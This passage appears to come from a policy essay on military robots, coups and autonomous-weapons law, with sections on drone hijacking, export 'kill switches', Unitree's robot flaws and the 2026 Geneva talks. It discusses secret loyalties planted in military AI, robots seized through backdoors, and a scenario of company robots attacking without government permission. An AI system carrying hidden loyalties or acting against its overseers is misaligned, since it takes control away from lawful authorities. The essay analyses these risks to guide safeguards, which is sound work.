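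Crews and repairs would matter most once a coup had lasted a few weeks. A three-day coup, like the one in Moscow in 1991, could rely on the fuel, batteries and ammunition already in store. After a few weeks the robots would need spare parts and electricity, and the plotters would depend on factory workers and power engineers who had never agreed to help them. If the parts came from abroad, the exporter could refuse to send them.

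A leader who already governs has fewer of these problems, since officials and suppliers are used to working for him. Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against self-coups. He points to Venezuela, which went from a long-standing democracy to an authoritarian state as its leaders filled the courts and the legislature with supporters. A change like this takes years, and there may be no single moment when everyone has to choose a side. Surveillance would make it easier. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on the government. They also compare such a state to one funded by oil. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered or approved.

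Davidson gives some weight to the reasonable objection that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, but he suspects that one reason they seldom consider a coup is that it would have no chance of success. If he is right, an army of obedient robots could make a leader want to seize power as well as enable him to do it. He would not need the robots to pack the courts. He would need them to stay in office after losing an election or being ordered out by a judge, which is when past leaders have had to find out whether their soldiers would still obey.

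## Foreign-made and hacked robots, and the risk of war

A foreign government can gain power over another country's robots by hacking them, or by selling them and keeping control of the parts, data and updates. Either method could decide a battle. This threat could also help to start a war, because a state that expects to lose control of its robots soon has a reason to fight before that happens.

### The American drone that Iran captured

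In early December 2011, Iran announced that it had an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that pilots in the United States had been flying on a CIA mission. Iranian state television soon showed the drone almost intact.

Iran's military first said it had shot the drone down. Iranian officials then said they had captured it electronically, and an engineer who was studying it gave details in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists had jammed the link to its pilots, which left it flying on autopilot, and had then fed the autopilot a false position. According to him, the drone landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. The landing damaged its underside, he said, because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

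American officials blamed a malfunction. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said in ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) that the operators had lost control of the drone, with "no indication of hostile activity". According to Dawn (2011), one of the officials' main reasons was that the RQ-170 was programmed to fly home if it lost its link, so jamming should have sent it back to Afghanistan. They also said that encryption protected its controls. But the engineer claimed that Iran had exploited the programmed flight home, so that feature does not rule out his account.

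Outside experts doubted both stories. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, wrote that a simple malfunction made little sense, since the photographs showed a drone that had not been shot down or crashed. He also assumed that the command channel was strongly encrypted, and thought a real takeover would mean a serious design failure.

Todd Humphreys, who studies satellite navigation at the University of Texas, doubted the Iranian claim because the drone probably used encrypted military navigation signals. His team then tried the idea on an easier target, as his research centre, WNCG, describes in *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). In June 2012 they sent false navigation signals to a hovering helicopter drone, an $80,000 model that police used. The signals made the autopilot register a false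 climb, so it flew the drone towards the ground. A safety pilot took over just before the drone would have crashed.

By July 2012 neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran got the RQ-170 intact. The engineer's account is possible, but it rests on one anonymous man whose government had already changed its story and wanted to look capable. American officials also had a strong reason to hide a weakness. Even if the engineer was right, Iran only chose where one unarmed drone would land, whereas a takeover in a war would involve sending drones on missions against their owner.

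### Could Washington switch off an ally's F-35s?

After President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, European newspapers began asking whether he could also disable American weapons their countries had bought. They were mainly concerned about the F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. The F-35 has a pilot on board, so it is not a robot, but the dispute shows what an exporter can do to a complicated weapon after selling it.

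Officials denied that the F-35 had a "kill switch". Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that one existed. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could remotely control or block the aircraft. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*.

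The military technology site TWZ, in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, found no evidence of a kill switch either, but argued that the United States doesn't need one. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker keep much of the technical data to themselves and limit the repairs foreign air forces may do. Many of the electronic units are sealed, and owners must send them to approved facilities for maintenance. Even with full support, spare parts are often in short supply.

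The jets also need up-to-date data on enemy air defences. Technicians load this data in a file before a mission, and the aircraft's computers use it to plot the route on which those defences are least likely to detect the jet. An American unit programs and tests these files for countries including Britain, Japan and Poland, and American policy forbids those countries to run their own tests outside the continental United States. An analyst quoted by TWZ says Britain asked for its own laboratory and Washington definitively refused in 2009.

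Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) that the United States cannot take control of a foreign F-35. But if it cut off maintenance, parts and access to its networks, she said, the fleet "would quickly be hobbled". The jets could still fly for a while, but they would be much more likely to be shot down.

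In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences, and stopped it from collecting jets it had paid for. Israel negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the American data network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. So a buyer can reduce its dependence if the seller agrees, but no other country has obtained these terms.

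Some experts think the worry about the F-35 is too narrow. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, pointed out that a country that also relies on America for targeting, satellites and munitions has bigger problems than the jet's data files. He estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the jet. A cut-off would also harm the United States, because it would break contracts and frighten other customers.

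Those customers became nervous again after SpaceX's satellite service slowed Ukraine's drones in October 2026, according to *Allies fear relying on US after Starshield disruption showed 'kill switch' threat* (Nerozzi, 2026). Canada was reviewing its planned purchase of nearly 90 F-35s. TGRT Haber's *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*, a Turkish report based on the Japan Times, says the Swedish Gripen is a possible alternative but would fit badly with Canada's American systems and the air defence network it shares with the United States.

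A cut-off would probably weaken autonomous robots sooner than it would F-35s. A pilot can make up for some outdated data by looking out of the window or asking a colleague, while a drone that recognises vehicles from a supplier's images may fail to recognise a new model. But cheap drones have simpler parts, which a capable buyer could learn to make. Software updates are the greater danger, because they could give the exporter the same power to change a robot's behaviour that Tesla would have over its humanoids.

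### Flaws in Unitree's robots

A supplier may also leave a way in by accident. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids from Unitree, the Chinese company that had signed the pledge against weaponising its robots. Someone within wireless range could gain full control of a robot, which could then compromise others nearby on its own. Earlier that year, the pair had reported that an older Unitree robot dog contained an undocumented remote access service.

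Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers. Ordinary careless programming would explain the flaw, so it does not show that the company or the Chinese government meant to control anyone's robots. These were also commercial machines, and an army would normally demand better protection. But armies in a hurry buy a lot of commercial technology, and a buyer that finds such a flaw may have to wait for the maker to fix it.

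The Unitree case matters more for a war than the Iranian one because many machines shared the same weakness. Iran would have needed to repeat its deception for every drone. An attacker whose hack spreads from robot to robot could take over a group of them with little more effort than the first one took, if they run the same software and nobody disconnects them in time.

### Taking over an army instead of destroying it

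In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon compress about a century of technological progress into less than a decade. One danger they list is that someone could take over an automated military through backdoors, political subversion, instructions planted by insiders or a cyberattack. They add in a footnote that cyberattacks seem particularly attractive to a country's enemies because they can transfer military power to the attacker, while most other attacks only disable it.

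Suppose two countries have 100 identical robots each. If one destroys 30 of the other's, it leads by 100 to 70. If it takes over those 30 instead, it leads by 130 to 70, so its lead is 60 robots instead of 30.

The effect on a battle could be larger still. In a simple model devised by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, every fighter can aim at any enemy, and a side's strength rises with the square of its numbers. Suppose two countries have 100 robots each and fight until one has none left. If one country disables 30 of the other's robots before the battle, the model predicts that it wins with about 71 survivors. If it takes over those 30 robots instead, it wins with about 110, more than it had at the start.

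This arithmetic assumes that the captured robots fight as well for their new owner as they did for the old one, and keep doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate how likely that is. If the original owner can shut down the 30 hijacked robots, the attacker's lead falls to 100 to 70, the same as if it had destroyed them. An army might therefore want to be able to disable its own robots remotely, though it would be foolish to let a foreign supplier do so.

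### How a future takeover could cause a war today

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a pressure towards war that doesn't depend on hacking. If one great power is about to overtake another, the leader may attack while it still has the advantage. A country might attack for the same reason if it expected a rival to learn how to take over its robots.

War is wasteful, so two states should usually both prefer a deal that reflects what fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders may bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which they fight because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain once power has shifted. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how a large and rapid shift in power can lead to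 war in this way.

In a simple example, states A and B are in a dispute over a province worth 100 to each of them. A war would do damage worth 10 to each side. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, but that will fall to 20 per cent once B can take over A's robots. Each side's expected return from war is its chance of winning times 100, minus the 10 in damage.

| | A's return from war | B's return from war | Shares for A that neither side would fight to change |
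|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 − 10 = 50 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 50 to 70 |
| After B can take over A's robots | 20 − 10 = 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 10 to 30 |

If the states could sign a binding agreement to split the province 60–40, A would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, and B would get 40 instead of 30. But B cannot bind itself, and once it can take over A's robots, it will expect 70 from a war and will not settle for 40. A would get at most 30 by waiting, so it attacks now, when it expects 50. This happens even though both states understand the situation perfectly. B may mean to keep its promise, but A cannot rely on it, because B's next leader would have the same reason to break it.

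In this example, A is certain to prefer war if its chance of winning will fall by more than 20 percentage points, the combined cost of the war to both sides. If its chance fell only to 45 per cent, a later deal could give it anything from 35 to 55, so it might do better by waiting. A is much less likely to attack if war costs more. If fighting cost each side 30 instead of 10, A would get 30 by attacking today and could get as much as 50 later, even if its chance of winning fell to 20 per cent. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than the province was worth, so a threat to their robots would be much less likely to make them fight.

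A could prefer war to waiting even if it were not sure that B would learn to take over its robots. Suppose the two sides always settle in the middle of the range that both prefer to war. A then gets 60 if B never learns to take over the robots and 20 if it does. If A thinks B has more than a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, waiting is worth less to A than the 50 it expects from war.

If B has something to give that it cannot take back, it could also offer that to A in return for peace. Even if A expected only 10 from the later deal, receiving 40 now would leave it no worse off than going to war would. B would still end up with 50, compared with 30 from fighting. Money might work, but B would have to hand it over before it gained its advantage.

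A's most obvious alternative to war is to repair its robots, which in most cases would be far cheaper. But a repair can create the same problem for the other side. Suppose B has a secret way into A's robots that gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning, and learns that A will soon close it, which will cut that chance to 40 per cent. B gets 70 by fighting before the repair and at most 50 by waiting, so it has a reason to attack first. An army that discovers such a flaw would be wise to fix it before announcing the repair.

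### Cheaper wars and short-lived hacks

Automation could also make war more likely. Erik Gartzke, an American political scientist, argues in *Blood and Robots* (2019) that states which fight with machines risk fewer of their own soldiers and so may use force more readily. In the example of A and B, if robots cut the cost of war from 10 to 5 for each side, a fall of just over 10 percentage points in A's chances would be enough to make it attack.

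Gartzke doubts, though, that losses in such wars would stay low. Losing a thousand machines costs a government money but puts less pressure on it than losing a thousand people, so its enemy may attack civilians to hurt it instead. If leaders expected this, which they may not, they would expect war to do much more harm than the loss of the robots, and the danger of a preventive attack would shrink again.

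In an earlier article, *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke argued that cyberattacks rarely settle a conflict by themselves because their effects are mostly temporary. The victim can repair its systems and keep fighting. The attacker gains something lasting only if it uses the confusion to take physical action, such as occupying territory. By this reasoning, a state that hijacked its neighbour's robots for one night would need forces ready at the border that night to gain anything lasting.

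Secrecy makes bargaining harder too. A country can parade its tanks to show a rival that fighting would be a mistake, but if B shows that it can take over A's robots, A will look for the flaw and fix it. B therefore has to keep this ability secret, and A may keep demanding terms that its strength no longer justifies. Hidden weaknesses may therefore make wars from misjudgement more likely. They may also make preventive wars rarer, because A often won't know that it is about to lose its advantage.

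### How far would a takeover get?

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, gives a reason to doubt that anyone could use a stolen army well. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI mainly makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as what a picture shows. To act on a prediction, an organisation also needs good data and people who can judge what matters. Companies can get both because they work in fairly orderly conditions, with laws, shared technical standards and repeated transactions. Both are harder to get in war, which is rare and chaotic, and where the enemy deliberately changes the conditions.

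His main historical example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before a real attack. He wrote that ordinary military software became reliable only because people corrected it in the field, sometimes by flying programmers out to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

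A hijacker would face a worse version of the same difficulty, because he would have to run somebody else's robots in the middle of a battle, without the crews who know their faults or the supplies that keep them going. It would usually be much easier to make the robots stop, wander off or fire at the wrong place than to make them fight well for a new side. That could still lose their owner the battle, but the effect would be closer to destroying the robots than to adding them to the hijacker's own force.

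The footage that trained Ukraine's Hornet drones shows that a long war can supply the data for at least a narrow task. This weakens Lindsay's claims that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away and that good combat data is scarce. His point about judgment has held up better, since Ukrainian officers still decide where to send the drones.

Lindsay is also mistaken, or at least too sweeping, when he writes that war breaks out only if at least one side is confused about the balance of power and interests. A and B fight without any confusion. But his view of conflict between closely connected societies bears on the F-35 and Unitree cases. The shared networks and standards that make AI work also give intruders more to exploit, and he observes that such contests tend to be drawn out and ambiguous. Rivals might spend years quietly breaking into each other's robots and removing each other's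 access, with nobody gaining enough to risk a war.

Autonomy offers some protection, because a robot that needs no link gives a jammer less to attack. The News Tribune cites what appears to be an April 2011 report by an American Air Force advisory board, which called communications links a "primary target of the adversary". But on the engineer's account, the Iranians cut the RQ-170's link so that it would fly by itself, and then deceived the autopilot. A more autonomous robot still depends on its sensors, its positioning system and the software loaded before take-off. With no live picture to watch, its owner may also be slower to notice an intrusion. The owner may be less able to take back control too, whereas Humphreys' drone survived because a person was standing by to fly it.

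### Has anyone fought over control of a robot?

No war is known to have started over control of robots. The United States came closest in 2011, when officials considered bombing an RQ-170 drone lost in Iran, or sending a special operations team to destroy or perhaps recover it, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. They did neither, and President Obama asked Iran to return the drone, but Iran kept it. When Iranian officials later claimed to be copying it and extracting its data, Defence Secretary Leon Panetta told reporters he seriously doubted they could, Fox News reported.

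The American decision is weak evidence about what states would do in future, because officials were worried about losing secrets and one spy drone made no difference to who would win a war. Nobody has yet had to decide what to do about a rival that might soon take over most of an army. A leader in that position would also struggle to know what to attack. A state that fears a nuclear weapon can bomb a reactor, but hackers can work almost anywhere and keep copies of everything, so a state that started a preventive war might have to defeat the whole rival country to remove the threat.

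Robots could also cause a war without anyone taking them over. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which states guard their borders with millions of drones and program "red lines" into them, partly to look tough in negotiations. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones attack at once. That attack crosses a deeper red line for the first side and triggers its drones in turn, while leaders who want to stop the fighting are afraid of seeming weak. In another scenario, a robotics company destroys foreign spy drones over its site and then attacks the country that sent them, without permission from its own government. The government sends police, then soldiers, and ends up fighting the company's robots.

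Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to show how AI could kill nearly everyone, so they chose the worst turn at each step. Real commanders could build in delays, limit the size of the first response or require a person to approve the next one. But the border scenario shows a weakness that a hacker could exploit without controlling any weapons. Humphreys' team made an autopilot register a climb that wasn't happening. If someone made a border system register an invasion in the same way, its drones could attack a neighbour whose forces had not moved.

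## The Geneva talks on human control of weapons

Drones can start a war over a false reading only if they are allowed to attack without human approval. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed whether international law should restrict such weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on what the rules might contain, but in November they failed to agree that the rules should be binding.

### A convention that works by consensus

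The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol, which would bind only the countries that accepted it.

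The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. The parties have not restricted a new kind of weapon for about 30 years, though in 2003 they agreed a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions had to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, and concluded it in 2008, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a Guardian report. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Reaching consensus is slow, but it means that any rule the parties adopt has the consent of the countries with the largest armies.

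In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts from their governments to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years. On the last evening, 4 September 2026, he stopped the clock so the talks could continue, and delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September.

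### What the elements would require of a commander

The *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025 by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), sets out the rules in detail. It covers any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person described its targets to it beforehand.

On the last day, in den Bosch said the group understood its definition to depend on what a weapon can do, not its intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Altius drone might therefore count as autonomous even when its operator approves every attack, if it could also attack without approval. He also said the definition distinguishes between a particular formation that officers have identified and a whole class of targets. Drones that search for any tank of a given type count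 as autonomous, and the Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction.

The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons, and lists the main ways to ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations;
- the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
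- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, even by learning as it goes;
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to stop enemy fuel trucks from reaching the front at night, using one-way drones that find their own targets. She limits them to military fuel trucks on a 12-kilometre stretch of road between midnight and 2 am. Each drone can strike only once, so if she launches 15, they can make at most 15 attacks. If they find no targets there, they must not move to another road on their own. If their software cannot reliably tell a military fuel truck from a milk tanker, she may not use them where civilians drive, because the draft prohibits attacks whose effects she cannot anticipate and limit.

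The draft requires limits but gives no figures, so another commander might allow two weeks and a whole province and argue that this was appropriate in his context. The power to intervene may also be weaker than it sounds, because the clause on deactivation uses "and/or". A drone with a timer that destroys it at 2 am could comply even if the commander had no way to call it back at 1 am.

Delegates disagreed about how direct the control had to be. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes how In den Bosch had asked them whether people could exercise it before the weapon selects a target. Türkiye said on the last day that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control". On that reading, the commander in the example has exercised the required control once she has launched the drones within proper limits.

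The version the group adopted in September was weaker than the draft. It kept the definition, the principle that the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to provisions with wide support. The cuts removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

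In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for stricter rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also proposed limiting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus that is carrying troops, but the bus may be carrying civilians again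 by the time the weapon strikes. The December draft had restricted these weapons to military objects, but the July draft no longer did.

### Is existing law enough?

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them disproportionate harm. Russia argues that this is enough. In September, its delegate said that the law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

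A massacre is illegal whether a person or a program picks the victims, and an accurate drone may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. Militaries have also used some autonomous weapons for a long time. In 2024, when the UN secretary-general asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons, the United States pointed to Aegis and Phalanx, systems that defend its ships against missiles, and said that forces had used them for decades "without controversy".

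The ships' defences are an easy case, though, because few other things look like a missile flying at a warship. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. Existing law requires the commander to take precautions but does not specify how long a weapon may search by itself, or over how large an area. Austria fears that every country will answer such questions differently. States have written rules for particular weapons before. They banned blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited unnecessary suffering, and the specific ban left soldiers and manufacturers with much less to argue about.

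The elements are not yet that clear. According to a post on Articles of War, a blog run from the US military academy at West Point, the experts' final report does little more than repeat existing law. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations. A treaty with the same wording would make the duties more visible and give diplomats something to cite, but a government could probably still find a legal argument for leaving its drones out for two weeks.

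### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. A few days before, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. They accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

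In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that backed a treaty during the conference, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Antena 3 reports that Ukraine, China, Iran and many European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or said they were open to one. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which are all developing weapons that use AI, preferred an agreement without legal force.

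Russia led the opposition and delayed the proceedings from the first day. Participating diplomats said it obstructed the talks deliberately and did not negotiate in good faith. Procedural disputes took up so much of the week that the conference never reviewed how states were implementing the convention, as it normally would. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president of the conference because several countries outside the convention could not attend the negotiations.

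The United States was also unwilling to commit to a binding treaty, but the same diplomats said its delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. They also proposed allowing five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, rejected this and said states could negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

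The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument by consensus. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The compromise probably gives Russia what it wanted. At the September meeting, its delegate had asked for a new mandate that would keep the group as a forum for discussion. Russia can block a treaty in 2028 as easily as it did in 2026, and the experts' recommendation will also need consensus. The other side gained a text to work on and a deadline for governments to state their position on its legal form.

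The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, and urged states to act on an October vote in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee had approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC says 163 states backed it, according to an Anews report. The committee decides by majority, so no country could veto the resolution, but the resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate. Far fewer countries called for a treaty in November, so some of the 163 may have been voting for a non-binding instrument.

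Supporters of a treaty could now take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. They would probably get a stronger treaty there, but fewer of the countries that build most of the weapons would sign it.

### Which human?

Even a strong treaty might do little against the seizures of power that Forethought describes, because the rules are meant for lawful officers like the brigade commander with her 15 drones. She wants to win a battle without killing civilians, and limits on area, time and targets help her do that. They also let her superiors check afterwards whether she took proper care.

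Suppose a general has seized the defence ministry and is using the army's drones against soldiers loyal to the government. He watches every video feed and approves each strike himself. He has set an area, a time limit and a type of target, and can recall the drones at any time. If he attacks only armed soldiers during an armed conflict, he could satisfy every element on human control, and do so more thoroughly than the brigade commander, who never sees her targets. If his drones could not attack without approval, the text would not apply to them.

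The phrase "responsible chain of command" is the one most likely to rule out the general's conduct, but it doesn't require lawful authority. In the law of war, a responsible commander is one who directs his troops and answers for what they do, and a 1977 protocol on civil wars applies the words "under responsible command" to rebel forces as well. The general has staff officers, gives them orders and could punish them for disobeying, so he has a chain of command in this sense. Trump's June memorandum is stricter, because it also requires a lawful objective, but a president carrying out a self-coup would claim to have one.

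The law of war applies regardless of who deserves to rule, and for good reason. Each side in a civil war usually claims to be the rightful government, and if the rules protected only the rightful side, both would feel free to ignore them. To specify in a weapons treaty who may lawfully command a weapon, diplomats would also have to agree on which governments are lawful, and 128 countries would not reach consensus on that. Each country therefore has to specify in its own law whose orders its robots may follow.

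A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars, but it excludes riots and other "internal disturbances", and a coup usually starts as something less than a war. By the time the fighting is heavy enough for the law of armed conflict to apply, the plotters may already have won or lost. The Soviet plotters lost within three days.

The same exclusion leaves out most police work. If a government sends armed drones over a protest, mainly human rights law applies, and police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. That is stricter than the law of war, which lets an army attack enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers. The ICRC warns that police could end up with autonomous weapons built to target people, and thinks that using them in policing would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

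Campaigners wanted the elements to cover this. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Docherty delivered on 1 September, welcomed a draft reference to international law in general because it included human rights law. The adopted text refers only to humanitarian law, and the mandate for 2027 and 2028 concentrates on it. The 2001 amendment still allows states to give a new protocol a wider scope, but Russia and the United States have just argued for a narrower one. A rule about autonomy would not have affected the Dallas police, who steered their robot by hand.

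### How a limit on autonomy could still help

A treaty that limits how long armies can leave robots to act alone might make coups harder, even if it doesn't mention coups. Armies would need more people to run the robots, so a plotter would need the cooperation of more people.

Suppose a treaty went further than the elements and limited each launch order to ten drones. A plotter who wanted to use 10,000 drones, which Tom Davidson guessed might be enough, would need 1,000 orders. If an officer spent five minutes checking each one, the work would take about 83 hours, so the plotter would need 11 officers to finish in an eight-hour day. Any of them could refuse, delay or warn somebody. But if the plotter approved each order himself in two seconds, he could finish alone in 33 minutes.

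The rule therefore protects people only if approval takes real effort or has to come from different officers. Armies are moving towards faster approval. According to journalistic investigations that Antena 3 mentions, the American military aims to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with the help of AI. Requiring human approval of each decision would leave that system in place, but limiting how many one officer could approve in an hour would force the army to employ more officers or attack fewer targets. Its generals would object to that constraint, which is also what might allow the limit to stop a coup.

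A coup leader would not feel bound by a treaty, but he could be stopped if his machines lacked the ability he needed, so the cuts of September 2026 matter more than they may seem to. A rule about use alone lets an army buy drones that can hunt people by themselves, as long as officers keep that function switched off in unlawful situations. A plotter would only have to switch it on. If a treaty also banned developing and producing autonomous weapons that target people, he would have to write and test the software himself or rely on operators who could refuse. In den Bosch's explanation that a weapon's capability is what counts would help here, because a manufacturer could not escape such a ban by saying that the function can be switched off.

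Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on producing autonomous weapons. They can count missiles, but a software update could add autonomous targeting to thousands of drones overnight, and no army would readily show foreigners its code. The ban would be most useful against plotters in countries that obeyed it in good faith, because engineers there would never have built autonomous targeting for the plotters to use.

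Arms control between rivals often fails if one of them stays out, but a treaty can protect people from their own military without every country joining. A limit on Ukraine's robots would protect Ukrainians from a future Ukrainian general even if Russia rejected it. But Ukraine also has to defend itself against Russia, and its drone crews are trying to rely less on operators and radio links. Its government said in November that it supported a protocol or was at least open to one. It would probably be more willing to accept a ban on weapons that hunt people than a cap on how many drones one officer may launch.

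## Proposals to keep robots from serving one person

A country has to decide who may command its robots through its own laws, contracts and machines, because a weapons treaty won't settle that question. Forethought's report on coups recommends several ways to do this. Legal scholars have proposed machines that refuse illegal orders, and American senators introduced at least five bills on military AI in 2026. These proposals guard against different people, so a measure that stops a dishonest engineer may not stop a president who gives his orders openly.

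### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies develop their AI with several independent companies, mainly to limit the damage from a secret loyalty. A plotter inside one company could then corrupt only part of the army, and AI from the other companies could watch for suspicious behaviour. Procurement officials could enforce this by capping each company's share of the contracts. President Trump's June memorandum already encourages buying from several companies, though its aim is speed. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the best models from multiple vendors, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill.

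Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having built a secret loyalty into its robots. If one company supplies every robot, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole army is compromised. If four companies each supply a quarter, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one quarter is compromised rises to about 34 per cent. But the chance that half the army or more is compromised falls to about 5 per cent, and the chance that all of it is compromised falls to one in 10,000. If two suppliers were corrupt, their robots would probably also be loyal to different people.

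Tom Davidson warned that a quarter of an army may still be enough for a coup if the rest stands by, so splitting a robot force among four suppliers works as a safeguard only if the other three-quarters will resist. The suppliers must also be independent in practice. Four drone makers that build on the same AI model, or control their drones through the same satellite network, share a weakness that is easy to miss because their contracts are separate.

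Using several suppliers does not protect against singular loyalty, because all four companies could honestly build robots that obey the president above the law. It also costs more money, because troops need more training and more kinds of spare parts, and engineers must make four systems work together.

### Limiting how many robots one person commands

Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. In its report, Forethought does not specify how many robots a coup would take. The number would vary by country, because some capitals would take a larger force to seize than others.

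An army could limit a general's power fairly easily by giving him the keys to only a few hundred armed robots. The head of state is harder to limit because his lawful authority covers the whole force. The army would have to keep him from commanding the robots directly. His order might instead go to 20 commanders, each with the keys to their own machines, and any of them could refuse.

A leader could dismiss commanders who refused and appoint others. To prevent this, a new commander's keys might work only after several days, or once the legislature confirmed the appointment. But commanders die in wars, and their units cannot wait for days, so deputies would need working keys in advance. A plotter would then look for disloyal deputies, much as the Soviet plotters of 1991 relied on the men who held the other two nuclear briefcases.

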